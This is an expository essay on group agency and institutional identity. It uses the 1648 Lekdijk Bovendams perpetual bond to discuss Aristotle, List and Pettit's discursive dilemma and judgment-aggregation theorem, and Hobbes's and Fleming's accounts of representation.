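# Group Agency and Why Institutional Commitments Survive Turnover of Their Members

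## How an institution can owe something after everyone in it has changed

Group agency is the capacity of an organised group, such as a company, a church or a state, to form its own goals and judgements and act on them. Philosophers and lawyers study it partly because people assume it in many ordinary arrangements. Investors lend to governments that will have left office long before the loan falls due, and states sign treaties that should outlast their negotiators. In such cases people treat the institution itself as owing something, even after its members have retired or died. Thinkers since Aristotle have argued over whether this makes sense, and what an institution must be like for it to do so.

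A small Dutch debt makes a convenient test case, because nearly everything around it has changed since 1648 and somebody still pays the interest.

### The Lekdijk bond

On 15 May 1648 the Hoogheemraadschap Lekdijk Bovendams, a water board that maintained a dike on the river Lek near Utrecht, borrowed 1,000 Carolus guilders from Niclaes de Meijer, the canon of a Utrecht church. The board's *cameraer* (treasurer), Johan van Hogenhouck, promised to pay 50 guilders a year in perpetuity to de Meijer or "his successors or assigns", according to Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst in *Infinity has a price*. The money paid workers to repair a row of piers that kept the current from eroding the bank. The loan had no repayment date. The board kept no register of owners, and whoever presented the document could collect. Payments were recorded on the document itself until 1943, and after that on an attached sheet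 of paper. Yale's Beinecke Library has owned the bond since 2003.

The interest fell from 5 per cent to 3.5 and then 2.5 per cent during the seventeenth century, according to the university's news article *A living artifact from the Dutch Golden Age*. At the lowest rate the bond yields 25 guilders a year, now €11.35. The latest documented payment to Yale dates from September 2015, when the library's curator travelled to the Netherlands and collected €136.20 for twelve years. The curator, Young (2016), describes the trip in *Bonded*. Euronext (2024) announced a payment in September 2024 on two other bonds from the same board, from 1638 and 1765. De Stichtse Rijnlanden's *Waterveiligheidsrapportage 2024* mentions another payment in December 2024 to the New York Stock Exchange, which owns one of the board's bonds from 1624.

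Lekdijk Bovendams, the body that borrowed the money, no longer exists. Its assets and liabilities passed to successor organisations and ended up with De Stichtse Rijnlanden, the water board that pays today, according to Guinness World Records' *Oldest active bond*. A royal decree in the Dutch official gazette, Staatsblad's *Besluit van 12 december 1994 tot instelling en reglementering van het Hoogheemraadschap* (1994), abolished two water boards, one of which was already called De Stichtse Rijnlanden, and set up the present board under that name from 1 January 1995.

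A promise seems to bind only the one who made it, so why should this new board owe Yale anything? If a woman promises to mend her neighbour's fence and then dies, the next people to live in her house don't have to mend it. Her estate may have to settle her debts, but only out of what she left. Van Hogenhouck, the directors he acted for and the canon who trusted them died centuries ago, yet a board that none of them had heard of still pays the money.

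These three claims cannot all be true: a promise binds only its maker, everyone who made the promise of 1648 is dead, and someone still owes interest on it.

Hardly anyone who lends to governments believes that a long-dated loan becomes a gift once the ministers who signed for it have died. Yet that would follow from the reasoning of a sceptic who says that nobody still owes the interest on this bond, and that the payments are a courtesy or cheap publicity. The sceptic's view has some plausibility for this bond, because the payment of September 2024 came with a gong ceremony at the Amsterdam exchange, which was inexpensive advertising.

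Another solution is to say that the board made the promise and van Hogenhouck only spoke for it. The board outlived him and was still issuing bonds in 1765, so the maker of the promise did not die with him. Or one can deny that promises bind only their makers, and allow a debt to pass from one party to another, as a house does. Both explanations seem necessary for the Lekdijk bond. The original board owed the debt for a long time while its personnel changed, and then the board disappeared and the debt passed to another party.

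### Aristotle's question

Aristotle discussed this problem in the *Politics* (book III, chapter 3). When a democracy replaced an oligarchy or a tyranny, some citizens did not want to honour public contracts, arguing that the tyrant rather than the city had made them. They added that such regimes rest on force and do not serve the common good. Aristotle pointed out that this argument would equally discredit the acts of any democracy that ruled by force.

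Aristotle then asked what makes a city the same city over time. He proposed that a city is a partnership of citizens under a constitution, so a city with a new constitution is, in the main, a new city. He compared this to a chorus, since the same performers can form a comic chorus one day and a tragic chorus another, and those are two different choruses. He thought that walls could not be what makes a city the same, because one could build a wall around the whole Peloponnese without making it one city. He also ruled out a fixed population, because people are always dying and being born, much as a river keeps its name while water flows in and out of it.

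Aristotle did not conclude that a city's debts lapse when its constitution changes, though this seems to follow if a new constitution makes a new city. He wrote that whether justice requires the city to pay after such a change is a different question, and he did not answer it.

The political theorist Sean Fleming, author of *Leviathan on a Leash*, a book on the responsibilities of states, says Aristotle was the first to ask how a state persists through such changes. In an interview with Wessels, *Dr Sean Fleming*, he doubted that anyone has a good answer even now. Lechner's review of the book, *Lechner on Leviathan on a Leash*, divides the modern puzzle into two questions about an inherited national debt: whether the present state is identical to the one that borrowed, and whether the officials who borrowed were acting legitimately. Aristotle's democrats treated these as one question. They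 could have accepted that Athens or Thebes was the same city as before and still argued that the tyrant's loans were never the city's.

### Terms

A few words need fixed meanings before these questions can come apart cleanly.

A *set*, in the logician's sense, is defined entirely by its members. The people who ran Lekdijk Bovendams on the day of the loan form a set, and replacing one of them produces a different set. A *group* can remain the same group through such a change, as the board those people ran did when a director died.

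A *group agent* is an organised group that forms goals and judgements of its own and acts on them. The population of Utrecht remains the same population as people come and go, but it is not a group agent because it decides nothing as a population. Lekdijk Bovendams qualifies on any reasonable reading because it taxed, borrowed and chose where to build. *Yale's Dutch water bond* (2015), a legal history post, notes that it could also go to court against the counts of Culemborg or the States of Guelders. It is harder to explain how a group's judgement can be more than a tally of its members' opinions. The best-known attempt is by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit.

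A *member* is a person who fills a place in a group and can be replaced by someone else. *Turnover* is the replacement of members over time. The rules of 1994 gave the new water board a governing assembly of thirty members, elected for four years at a time. An *office* is a position with set powers and duties that stays in place when its holder leaves, such as that of the board's chair, the *dijkgraaf* or dike-reeve. Under the same rules, when the other members of the executive step down after an election, the dijkgraaf alone acts in the executive's place until at least two new members have accepted their seats. Because the rule gives this power to whoever holds the office, the board always has someone who can act for it.

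A *commitment* is an undertaking to someone that creates an obligation to them. Promises, debts and treaties are commitments, and the relevant one here is the 50 guilders a year for de Meijer. A plan creates no such obligation. If the board had merely decided to build another pier, it could have changed its mind without wronging anyone in particular, but dropping the payments would have wronged de Meijer.

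*Numerical identity* means being one and the same thing at two times, not merely similar. The goatskin at Yale is numerically identical to the one van Hogenhouck signed, although ink has since filled its margins. A perfect facsimile would be a different object. Two institutions can also look like one. The De Stichtse Rijnlanden that the decree abolished and the one it created shared a name and much of their territory, but in law they were two bodies.

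### Four questions about an old commitment

Fleming divides the problem of state responsibility into three questions. *Attribution* concerns what distinguishes an act of the state from a private act of someone in it. *Identity* concerns how the state can persist through changes in its territory, membership or institutions. *Distribution* concerns who should bear the costs, given that a state can pay only through individuals. Fleming's own answers build on Thomas Hobbes's idea that a state acts only through representatives with authority to act in its name, but the questions do not depend on Hobbes, and they apply to water boards and churches as well as to states. All three are about what an institution owes and who should pay. One can add a fourth question, *compliance*, which is the factual one of whether the institution will keep the commitment. For the bond, each question has a different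 kind of answer.

Attribution is easy to establish in this case. Van Hogenhouck signed as the board's officer, for the board's purposes, and the money went into the board's piers. If he had instead used the board's seal to borrow for a new roof on his own house, the debt would not have been the board's, even if the same board had gone on existing for centuries (though a court might still have held it liable for trusting him with the seal). Fleming, in *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash*, stresses that holding a state responsible differs from holding a government or a leader responsible. His stock example in the interview, which is close to Aristotle's, is whether a dictator's borrowing creates a debt for the state or only for the dictator.

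It is much harder to say whether De Stichtse Rijnlanden is the same institution that took out the loan in 1648. It protects the same stretch of the Lek, and Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst point out that it even maintains the same piers the loan paid for, so one could say it is the old board under another name. Legally, however, it is the old board's successor. In a speech at an earlier interest payment, its dijkgraaf, Poelmann (2016), called the issuers of the bonds "our legal predecessors", a term an institution would not normally use for itself. If that description is right, the debt has outlasted the institution that borrowed the money.

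This is in tension with Fleming's remark to Wessels that a state's debts and obligations can persist only as long as the state does. The difference between a state and a water board may matter, because a state can legally assign a water board's debts to another body, but a collapsed state has no higher authority to reassign its own. Still, the bond shows that a debt does not necessarily end when the debtor ceases to exist.

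Identifying the debtor also doesn't settle who should fund the payments. De Stichtse Rijnlanden taxes its district, and *Jaaroverzicht HDSR 2025*, a summary by Partij voor de Dieren, one of the political parties on the board, puts the planned yield at about €185 million. Yale's interest of €11.35 a year is roughly one sixteen-millionth of that. None of today's taxpayers took part in the 1648 loan from a canon, and some live around Woerden, which had its own water board until the merger of 1995. The board could in principle charge the cost to the landowners nearest the piers, who benefit most from them, without changing the debt to Yale. The interest is too small for anyone to have reason to care who pays it. If it were large enough to close a school, the people of Woerden might reasonably ask why they should pay for the Lek piers.

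The water board has a good record of compliance. De Meijer's 5 per cent was about what Dutch government securities paid at the time. Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst infer from this that investors thought the board as safe a borrower as the new republic. It proved safer in 1810, after France had annexed the Netherlands, when the country defaulted on its sovereign debt but the board, which had its own power to tax, paid its interest in full. The cut from 5 to 2.5 per cent may have broken the promise, depending on whether the holders agreed to it.

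A surviving bond shows little about how long such debts usually last, though. Fortune's *A forever bond issued 400 years ago still pays interest* (2024) reports that the board sold more than fifty bonds after the flood of 1624 alone, but Euronext counts only seven of the board's old bonds that still bear interest. The gap doesn't measure defaults, because the board may have bought back many of the others, and owners lose paper. But perpetual loans tended to end early because of bad financing, government recall, war or revolution, according to a book chapter by Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst that the Yale article quotes. The same Yale collection includes a Dutch East India Company bond from about 1622 that pays nothing.

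Even a willing debtor can pay only if the creditor comes to collect. Nobody collected on Yale's bond between 1977 and 2003. According to the student newspaper, the Yale Daily News, the university has to present the bond about once a generation to keep it on the water board's books. The library allows the paper sheet to be taken to the Netherlands for this purpose, while the goatskin stays in New Haven.

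## How a group forms judgements of its own

For the Lekdijk debt to belong to the board, and not just to the directors who sat in 1648, the board must have been able to take a position of its own. Some philosophers deny that any group can do this. Pettit (2003) quotes one of them, Anthony Quinton, in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. Quinton thought that talk of a group's beliefs is an indirect way of talking about its members, so that "the working class is determined to resist this law" means that all or most workers are. If he was right, the board's judgement in any year is a tally of its directors' opinions that year, and a complete change of directors leaves nothing for the new ones to respect.

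List and Pettit argue that a group can't form its own judgements by tallying its members' views, because it will sooner or later contradict itself. They start from a modest idea of what an agent is.

### What makes something an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit define an agent as a system that has goals, forms representations of its surroundings, and acts to bring those surroundings into line with its goals, given how it represents them. Their example is a simple robot whose goal is to keep the bottles, cups and glasses on a table upright. Its receptors scan the table top, and when a bottle lies on its side, the robot rolls towards it, grips it and stands it up. If a cup has fallen at the far end of the table, the robot makes the different movements needed to right it. It counts as an agent, rather than a machine with one fixed motion, because it adapts its movements to the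 situation.

The definition requires neither consciousness nor any particular material. Pettit defends this by pointing out that nothing about the biological material of a brain seems inherently mental either. But an agent must work reasonably well. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen sets out List and Pettit's standards: an agent's beliefs should be true as far as possible, its beliefs and goals should be consistent, and it should act on them. A robot that registered one bottle as both standing and fallen could not determine whether to lift it.

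A water board can meet this definition. Its goal is to keep the land dry, its inspectors report where the dike is weak, and it sends workers there. Pettit grants that such an agent is limited. It perceives and remembers only through its members, makes yes-or-no judgements instead of holding degrees of belief, and has views only on matters close to its purpose. He describes groups like this as persons "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". Their main difficulty is staying consistent.

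### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q), so a finding of liability amounts to "p and q". The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to cases like this. The votes might fall as follows.

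| | p: valid contract? | q: breach? | p and q: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent. Judge 2, for instance, finds a contract but no breach, and so no liability. But if the court follows the majority on every question, it holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. This happens because two judges find a contract and two find a breach, but only Judge 1 finds both.

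Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that reasons about connected questions. Such a group can follow its members' views on each question, or it can make sure its judgements are consistent, but it cannot be certain of doing both.

A group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements even more than in the court. Pettit imagines three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the measure works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice, although each condition has the support of two of them. If the company reasons from the majority view on each condition, it will decide on a sacrifice that nobody supports. Quinton's account cannot accommodate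 this case, because the company's judgement cannot be a summary of what its members think about the sacrifice.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no voting rule can avoid the problem if it shares a few general features of majority voting.

Let N = {1, …, n} be the members of the group, with n ≥ 2, and let X be the set of propositions on which they judge. X contains at least p, q, and their conjunction p ∧ q, along with the negation of every proposition in it. Let Φᵢ be the set of propositions that member i accepts. An aggregation function F takes the members' sets (Φ₁, …, Φₙ) and returns one set, Φ, for the group. Let δᵢ(φ) be 1 if member i accepts the proposition φ and 0 if not.

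List and Pettit require every member's set to be *complete* (for each proposition in X, it contains the proposition or its negation), *consistent* (it never contains both) and *deductively closed* (it contains any proposition in X that follows from the others in the set). They then place three conditions on F.

| Condition | In words | In symbols | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of members' views, provided each member's own set is complete, consistent and deductively closed. | The domain of F is the set of all such profiles (Φ₁, …, Φₙ). | Rules that work only when members happen to agree enough |
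| Anonymity | It makes no difference which member holds which views. | F(Φ₁, …, Φₙ) = F(Φσ(1), …, Φσ(n)) for every permutation σ of N. | Dictators, casting votes, extra weight for experts |
| Systematicity | The group's verdict on a proposition depends only on members' verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions. | There is one function f: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1} such that, for every profile and every φ in X, φ ∈ Φ if and only if f(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1. | Deriving the group's view on one question from its views on others |

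The theorem is that no aggregation function that satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity can always give the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of judgements.

The court's votes are nearly enough to prove it. Under anonymity and systematicity, the verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it, not on who they are or what the proposition is about. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept ¬(p ∧ q), the denial of liability, so the court must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, deductive closure commits it to p ∧ q, which contradicts ¬(p ∧ q). If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept p ∧ q, because it has not accepted the negation. But p follows from p ∧ q, so the court must accept p, which it has not done.

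The same reasoning applies to larger odd-numbered groups if members are added in pairs, with one member of each pair accepting both p and q and the other rejecting both. Each pair adds one supporter to p, one to q and one to ¬(p ∧ q), so the three totals stay equal. In an even-numbered group, a similar arrangement gives p ∧ q and ¬(p ∧ q) equal support. The group must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

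The proof applies to two-thirds majorities, to unanimity and even to a rule under which the minority wins. The result resembles Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's preferences, and List and Pettit (2004) compared the two in a companion paper, also called *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Theorists have since worked out which sets of propositions make it impossible to meet all of a related list of demands (Dietrich and List 2009, *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*). These demands include that no member be a dictator and that the group accept whatever all its members accept.

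### How groups avoid contradiction

A group can escape the theorem only by dropping one of the conditions or by accepting less than full rationality.

A group could give up universal domain and hope that its members' views fall into an order that makes majority voting safe. If an odd number of members can be lined up from left to right so that, on every question, all those who say yes stand on one side of those who say no, the majority will always agree with the member in the middle, whose views are consistent. Discussion may bring members closer to such an order, but no group can count on it.

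Giving up anonymity means letting some people's judgements weigh more than others'. In the extreme case, a dictator decides everything. List and Pettit think company directors often have a milder version of this authority, though shareholders can revolt.

A group could also give up completeness by requiring a special majority. With k questions, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees that the accepted propositions do not contradict one another. The court has three questions, so it would need a majority of more than two-thirds, which means all three judges. In the example, it could reach no judgement on the contract, the breach or the liability. Giving up consistency or deductive closure instead would leave the group with judgements too confused to act on.

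List and Pettit prefer to drop systematicity. Under a *premise-based procedure*, the court votes on p and on q and deduces its verdict from the results, so it finds the defendant liable. Under a *conclusion-based procedure*, it votes only on liability, so the defendant goes free. The court then can't fully explain its decision, because it must reject either the contract or the breach, and the vote on liability doesn't determine which. According to *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021), Pettit has also favoured a more flexible method, in which members take a straw vote on everything, see where the results conflict, discuss which judgement to change, and vote again.

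When a group works in these ways, one can't infer its judgement on a question just from what its members think about that question. The premise-based court finds the defendant liable although only one judge in three would. Pettit insists that reproducing everything the members think, along with their readiness to accept a certain procedure, would still reproduce all the group's judgements. But the members' attitudes determine those judgements only when taken together, not proposition by proposition. Two courts whose judges hold identical opinions can reach opposite verdicts if one reasons from the premises and the other votes on the conclusion.

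### The dilemma over time

The court decides about contract, breach and liability together. Many groups never vote on their reasons, because members who agree on a decision often support it for different reasons. Pettit argues that such a group will still face the discursive dilemma sooner or later if it has a lasting purpose, even if it takes only one decision at a time.

His argument begins with the fact that a group needs judgements to guide its actions, about what it can do and which means will work. These judgements accumulate, and eventually the group faces a question to which only one answer is consistent with them. The group can vote afresh and risk contradicting itself, or it can accept that answer.

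Pettit thinks that a group must avoid contradicting itself often. Actions that follow from conflicting judgements cannot all serve the same purpose, and a group that acted on them would lose its influence over its members and the respect of outsiders. Nobody could take seriously a group that restored consistency by revising its old judgement every time a new vote conflicted with it. A group must therefore use its past judgements as premises much of the time, though it may occasionally revoke one.

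Pettit illustrates this with a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to increase other spending. The example assumes that the party can't borrow the money. Member A opposes higher taxes and wants to pay for defence by cutting other spending. Member B also opposes higher taxes but would cut defence and spend more elsewhere. Member C would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget is workable, but if the party decides each issue by majority vote, it will promise more defence spending, more other spending and no tax increase.

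An opinion poll might find the same three majorities among the public, and nobody would accuse the public of hypocrisy. The party is open to criticism because it presents its positions as a single programme. Pettit adds that its members have to think of these positions as "ours". A member who knows only that a certain party rejected higher taxes in March can't conclude anything about what to do in September without adding that *we* are that party. Pettit makes this point about members in general, but it is especially relevant to newcomers, who can join without sharing the opinions that produced the record, as long as they accept the record as their own starting point.

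### One promise and three boards

Pettit's party has the same members from March to September. Old commitments raise the harder case in which the members change as well.

Imagine a port authority with a board of three. In 1990 it wants to build a breakwater, and a neighbouring fishing village objects that silt will collect in its harbour. To win the village over, the board promises to pay for dredging if the breakwater silts up the harbour. In 2005 a board with entirely new members studies a survey and concludes that it has. The village doesn't ask for the money until 2020, when the whole board has changed again.

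| Year | Question before the board | Votes for and against | Judgement on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Will we pay for dredging if the breakwater silts up the harbour? | 2 to 1 | yes |
| 2005 | Has the breakwater silted up the harbour? | 2 to 1 | yes |
| 2020 | Will we pay for dredging? | 0 to 3 | undecided |

If s stands for "the breakwater has silted up the harbour" and d for "we pay for dredging", the record contains s → d from 1990 and s from 2005. Together they entail d, but all three members in 2020 oppose paying. One accepts the survey but thinks the promise was a mistake, another thinks the promise was fair but doesn't believe the survey, and the third rejects both.

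In the court, a majority of the judges supported each premise. On the board, only one present member in three would have made the promise, and only one in three accepts the finding, so neither a premise-based vote among the present members nor a direct vote would lead to payment. The board decides to pay only if its members agree to reason from what earlier boards decided. The result still depends on people, namely the members of 1990 and 2005 who made those decisions and the present members who are willing to build on them.

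The board of 2020 can pay, rescind the promise, or overturn the finding about the silt, and any of these would leave its record consistent. If it refuses to pay while letting both earlier decisions stand, it contradicts them. Pettit's argument counts against contradiction and against habitually revising past decisions, but it does not determine which of the consistent options the board should choose. List and Pettit's requirement that beliefs fit the facts narrows the choice a little, because if the survey was sound, the cost of dredging is no reason to deny the silt, but the requirement still allows the board to rescind the promise.

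The board could also declare that every new board starts with an empty record. Some institutions do this for part of their business. In the United States, for example, unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends. But a port authority that did this for all its business could hardly finish a breakwater that took longer than one board's term to build, and the village would have had little reason to accept its assurance in 1990.

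### Whether the members are really in control

The discussion so far assumes that members vote for what they believe. Moen argues that they often have good reason not to, and that when they do not, we can explain what the group does without attributing a mind to it.

Moen's example is a committee that will give a junior academic tenure if and only if the candidate is a good researcher and a good teacher. The members' opinions follow the same pattern as the judges'. If everyone votes honestly under a premise-based procedure, the candidate gets tenure although two of the three members are opposed. But if those two care mainly about the outcome, the one who admires the candidate's research will vote that it is poor, and the one who admires the teaching will vote that the teaching is poor. The candidate then fails on both counts and is rejected, as under a conclusion-based procedure. If the two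 members care more about the committee's stated reasons than about the outcome, the candidate gets tenure under either procedure. Moen concludes that the members' preferences determine the result whichever procedure the committee uses.

Tactical voting can also give a group beliefs that none of its members holds. Moen describes a party whose three members all know that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them oppose a policy of cutting emissions, and they vote against the scientific claim so that the party can reject the policy without contradicting itself. Someone who predicted the party's position from what a rational agent would believe on the evidence would get it wrong.

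According to Moen, List and Pettit respond to this problem by arguing that people who care about getting the premises right have no reason to vote dishonestly under a premise-based procedure. They add that a group can encourage this attitude by admiring honest votes and disapproving of tactical ones. Moen answers that this works only if members know one another's real opinions and disapprove of dishonesty, which is unlikely when most of them benefit from it. Moen's answer is convincing for a committee that decides everything in one afternoon.

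The objection has less force when years separate the decisions. In 1990 the port authority's board could not vote tactically to control what would happen in 2020, because it didn't know what the survey would find or who would have to pay. The members of 2020 cannot go back and change that vote. The board of 2005 is more open to the objection, since it could foresee the bill and might have denied the silt to avoid paying. The later board also has a motive to reopen the finding. But Moen accepts that tactical voting leaves a group's judgements consistent, and a dishonest finding can constrain later boards as firmly as an honest one. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that groups track the truth than against the claim that their judgements can outlast their members.

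A different worry is that real groups look nothing like the model. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, drew on interviews with 21 people about the International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules more than a hundred countries have adopted. They used a later version of the theorem, which lists the group's own rationality as a fourth condition, and found that the board or its predecessor had broken each of the four.

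Two people chose the board's first fourteen members, largely because the members thought alike, so the range of opinions was never as wide as universal domain allows. Anonymity failed because supporters of valuing assets at market prices dominated the discussions by force of personality. Some board members also wrote text that the technical staff were supposed to draft independently. Systematicity failed under the board's predecessor, which had three years from 1995 to produce a set of core standards or lose the endorsement of the international regulator of stock exchanges. To save time, it copied much of an American standard on financial instruments almost word for word, with little debate about the details.

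Alexander and Morley argue that the beliefs, personalities and bargaining of individuals can explain all this, so a failure of systematicity doesn't show that a group has a mind that such explanations can't account for. They seem right, since members who trade votes also break systematicity, and we can explain why they do it without a group mind. Their argument doesn't affect the theorem, which proves that no group can satisfy all the conditions at once.

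The best available reply is that List and Pettit claim less than the objection suggests. In a passage that Alexander and Morley quote, they describe the autonomy of groups as "epistemological rather than ontological". They accept that groups consist of nothing more than individuals, but they think outsiders would have little chance of understanding or influencing a group by following each member separately. This weaker claim is enough for the fishing village, which may know nothing about the private opinions of the members in 2020 but can hold the board to what is in the minutes.

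The interviews and documents also offer a small test of Pettit's claim about records. The accounting board has a written framework of definitions. When it proposed a new standard on liabilities, critics objected that the draft's definition of "liability" conflicted with the framework, and the board withdrew the draft. It put its record ahead of its current plan, as Pettit would expect. But it left in force another standard with a very similar definition. Pettit warned that an inconsistent party would become a laughing-stock. A technical body can evidently tolerate some inconsistency, perhaps because fewer people notice.

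### Whether members stay separate agents

List and Pettit believe that people who form a group agent remain complete agents themselves. The philosopher Carol Rovane accepts that groups can be agents but denies that their members stay whole. In her view, an agent exists wherever someone works to make a set of thoughts and actions consistent from a single point of view. Human beings usually do this within one life, but nothing in nature guarantees it. When several people deliberate as one, the thoughts they contribute belong to the group's point of view, and each person is left with a point of view smaller than a whole human being's. On this account, a port authority member who privately wants to refuse to pay the village, but reasons towards payment at board meetings, would contain parts of two agents.

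Pettit replies that in such a conflict the human being decides whether to act for the group. People can usually choose whether to join a group and when to leave it. When Jones does what the group requires, others congratulate Jones, which reinforces Jones's sense of being one person throughout. Pettit also points to conflicts that shared reasons can't resolve, such as when serving the group's interest would damage Jones's career. Two people might compete or toss a coin, but it makes little sense to imagine Jones and the board doing either inside Jones's head.

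This reply describes how people ordinarily treat one another, and Rovane could answer that they might have drawn the boundaries differently. But Pettit's view makes turnover easier to understand. On his view, when a member from 1990 retires, a whole person leaves and the minutes remain. For Rovane, that member's thinking helped make up the board's point of view, so the board stays the same agent only if newcomers take up the deliberation as well as the minutes. Few large institutions may meet that standard, and she does not offer her account as a realistic model of most political decision-making. Still, it identifies something that keeping minutes can't guarantee, since a board that consulted them only to look for loopholes would not be continuing the reasoning behind them.

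### Consistency without a duty

Pettit explains how a board can hold a position that none of its present members shares. An institution needs this ability to make promises that others can rely on, because otherwise its promises would lapse whenever a new majority disliked them. Pettit also says that such a group is a person whom others can hold responsible, though whether it deserves blame is a separate matter.

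Being consistent with a record is different from owing something to someone. Suppose the port authority's board rescinds the promise in 2020 by a formal vote and notes its reasons. If the board rarely does this, Pettit's argument gives no ground for complaint. The village still has one, because it dropped its objections to the breakwater on the strength of the promise and now has to pay for the dredging itself. Its complaint would be just as good if the board's record were perfectly coherent.

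Pettit uses "commitment" for anything a group has on record, including its opinions and plans. A plan to repaint the board's offices if the budget allowed would have the same logical form as the promise to the village, and rescinding either would leave the record equally consistent. But only the promise, like the interest on the Lekdijk bond, is owed to someone.

The obligation can also exist where there is no inconsistency to avoid. If a fire had destroyed the 1990 minutes, the board could refuse to pay without contradicting anything in its files. It would still owe the village the money, although the village might struggle to prove it. Lekdijk Bovendams could not have cancelled its debt by correcting its own books either, because its creditor held the proof.

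## How an institution makes a promise in its own name

The water board owes Yale interest because van Hogenhouck signed a document for its predecessor. A person has to sign on an institution's behalf, and something about that person's position makes the signature count as the institution's. Philosophers disagree about what that something is, and their answers differ most in cases where the people involved have left.

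Suppose a rowing club of forty members needs a boathouse. Its treasurer signs for a bank loan of £60,000, repayable in ten equal annual instalments plus interest, and resigns the next day. By the time the ninth instalment falls due, none of the forty still belongs to the club. Most people would expect the bank to bill the club and not the former treasurer, but the reason is less obvious, since only the treasurer signed.

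### Hobbes's artificial person

In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes drew his answer from the theatre, noting that the Latin word *persona* could mean an actor's mask. He called someone who speaks or acts for another an *artificial person*, or actor, and the one who owns those words and acts the *author*. *Authorisation* gives the actor power to act so that the act counts as the author's. An agreement the actor makes with this authority binds the author "no less than if he had made it himself", but only within the limits of the commission.

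On this theory, a crowd becomes one person when every member authorises the same representative. Hobbes held that the representative supplies the unity, because the members remain many. But if the members are the authors, the forty rowers seem to owe the money, and the debt seems to end when they leave.

Fleming avoids this result by developing another of Hobbes's ideas. Hobbes allowed that a rector can represent a church, or an overseer a bridge. A bridge can't authorise anybody, so its owners or governors supply the authority. Fleming argues that Hobbes's state is a person of this kind, like the character Robin Hood, who needs an actor to play him. Subjects authorise representatives, the representatives act in the state's name, and the state passes the benefits and burdens on to its subjects.

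In the club, likewise, the members authorise the treasurer, the treasurer signs in the club's name, and the club raises the instalments from subscriptions. The club owes the bank from the moment of signing, while the treasurer owes nothing, just as an actor who leaves a play isn't liable for the character's debts. Fleming thinks treaties also need a third party, distinct from the government and the citizens, because obligations attached to either would lapse with every change of government or generation.

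*Leviathan Inc* (2021) disputes this reading of Hobbes and argues that representation by fiction does not create his state. Fleming says his theory rests on his interpretation of Hobbes, but one could adopt the idea of a represented character without believing that Hobbes held it.

The character Fleming describes has no mind, so it need not be a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. In *Reply to Critics*, Fleming argues that a representative's actions count as actions of the one represented, but the representative's intentions do not carry over. If a man asks an estate agent to buy him a house of any colour, and she picks a red one because she likes red, he has bought a red house without intending to. Similarly, a treasurer who privately hoped the club would default would still have promised on its behalf, but the dishonesty would be the treasurer's own.

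Pettit also borrows from Hobbes, but gives the group attitudes of its own. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), he argues that an authorised spokesperson's words create the group's attitudes rather than report existing ones, because the members have accepted that voice as authoritative. On this view, when the treasurer tells the bank that the club will repay, the club comes to intend to repay, even if most of the rowers have never thought about the loan.

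An institution's officers change after it signs an agreement. Hobbes argued in *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution* that because rulers and whole assemblies die, a state needs an "artificial eternity of life", by which he meant the right of succession. Fleming infers from this that a group remains one person as long as it has an unbroken chain of authorised representatives.

The club survives the treasurer's resignation, even while nobody holds the office, because its general meeting can elect a replacement. Hobbes discussed a similar case, an elected king who can't name an heir. The state dissolves when he dies unless some known person or assembly has the power to elect the next king. The club still owes the ninth instalment, provided that each set of officers took over from the last under the rules. Other theories of institutional identity deny that this chain of succession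 is enough to make it the same club.

The chain also has to start somewhere, but a club can't appoint a treasurer until it can act, and it seems unable to act until somebody represents it. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a similar puzzle against Pettit, who thinks that a group makes itself an agent by undertaking to reason collectively. Hobbes avoids the circle by having each founder authorise the first representative individually. Townsend tentatively suggests that a group's standing depends partly on outsiders who treat it as a person, as the bank does when it puts the club's name on the loan. Fleming rejects the equivalent claim about states, which he thinks exist whether or not other states recognise them.

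### Borrowing without authority

Hobbes's own rules on borrowing fit the club badly. In *Of Systems Subject, Political, and Private*, he asked who must repay a loan taken out by a body that operates under a sovereign, such as a town, college or trading company.

| Who borrows for the body | Who lends | Who must repay |
|---|---|---|
| A single representative | An outsider | The representative, from the common stock if there is any, otherwise from his own estate |
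| An assembly | An outsider | Those who voted for the loan, each for the whole sum until someone pays it |
| An assembly | One of its own members | The assembly, from the common stock only |
| The assembly of a merchants' company | An outsider | Every member of the company, each for the whole sum until someone pays it |

Under the first of these rules, the rowing club's former treasurer would still owe the £60,000 after resigning and losing control of the club's funds. Hobbes reasoned that a representative who could make the members pay whatever he borrowed would be their sovereign, and that an outsider who hasn't seen the body's rules can regard only the person who made the deal as the debtor. English law still often holds the people who authorised an unincorporated club's contract liable for it.

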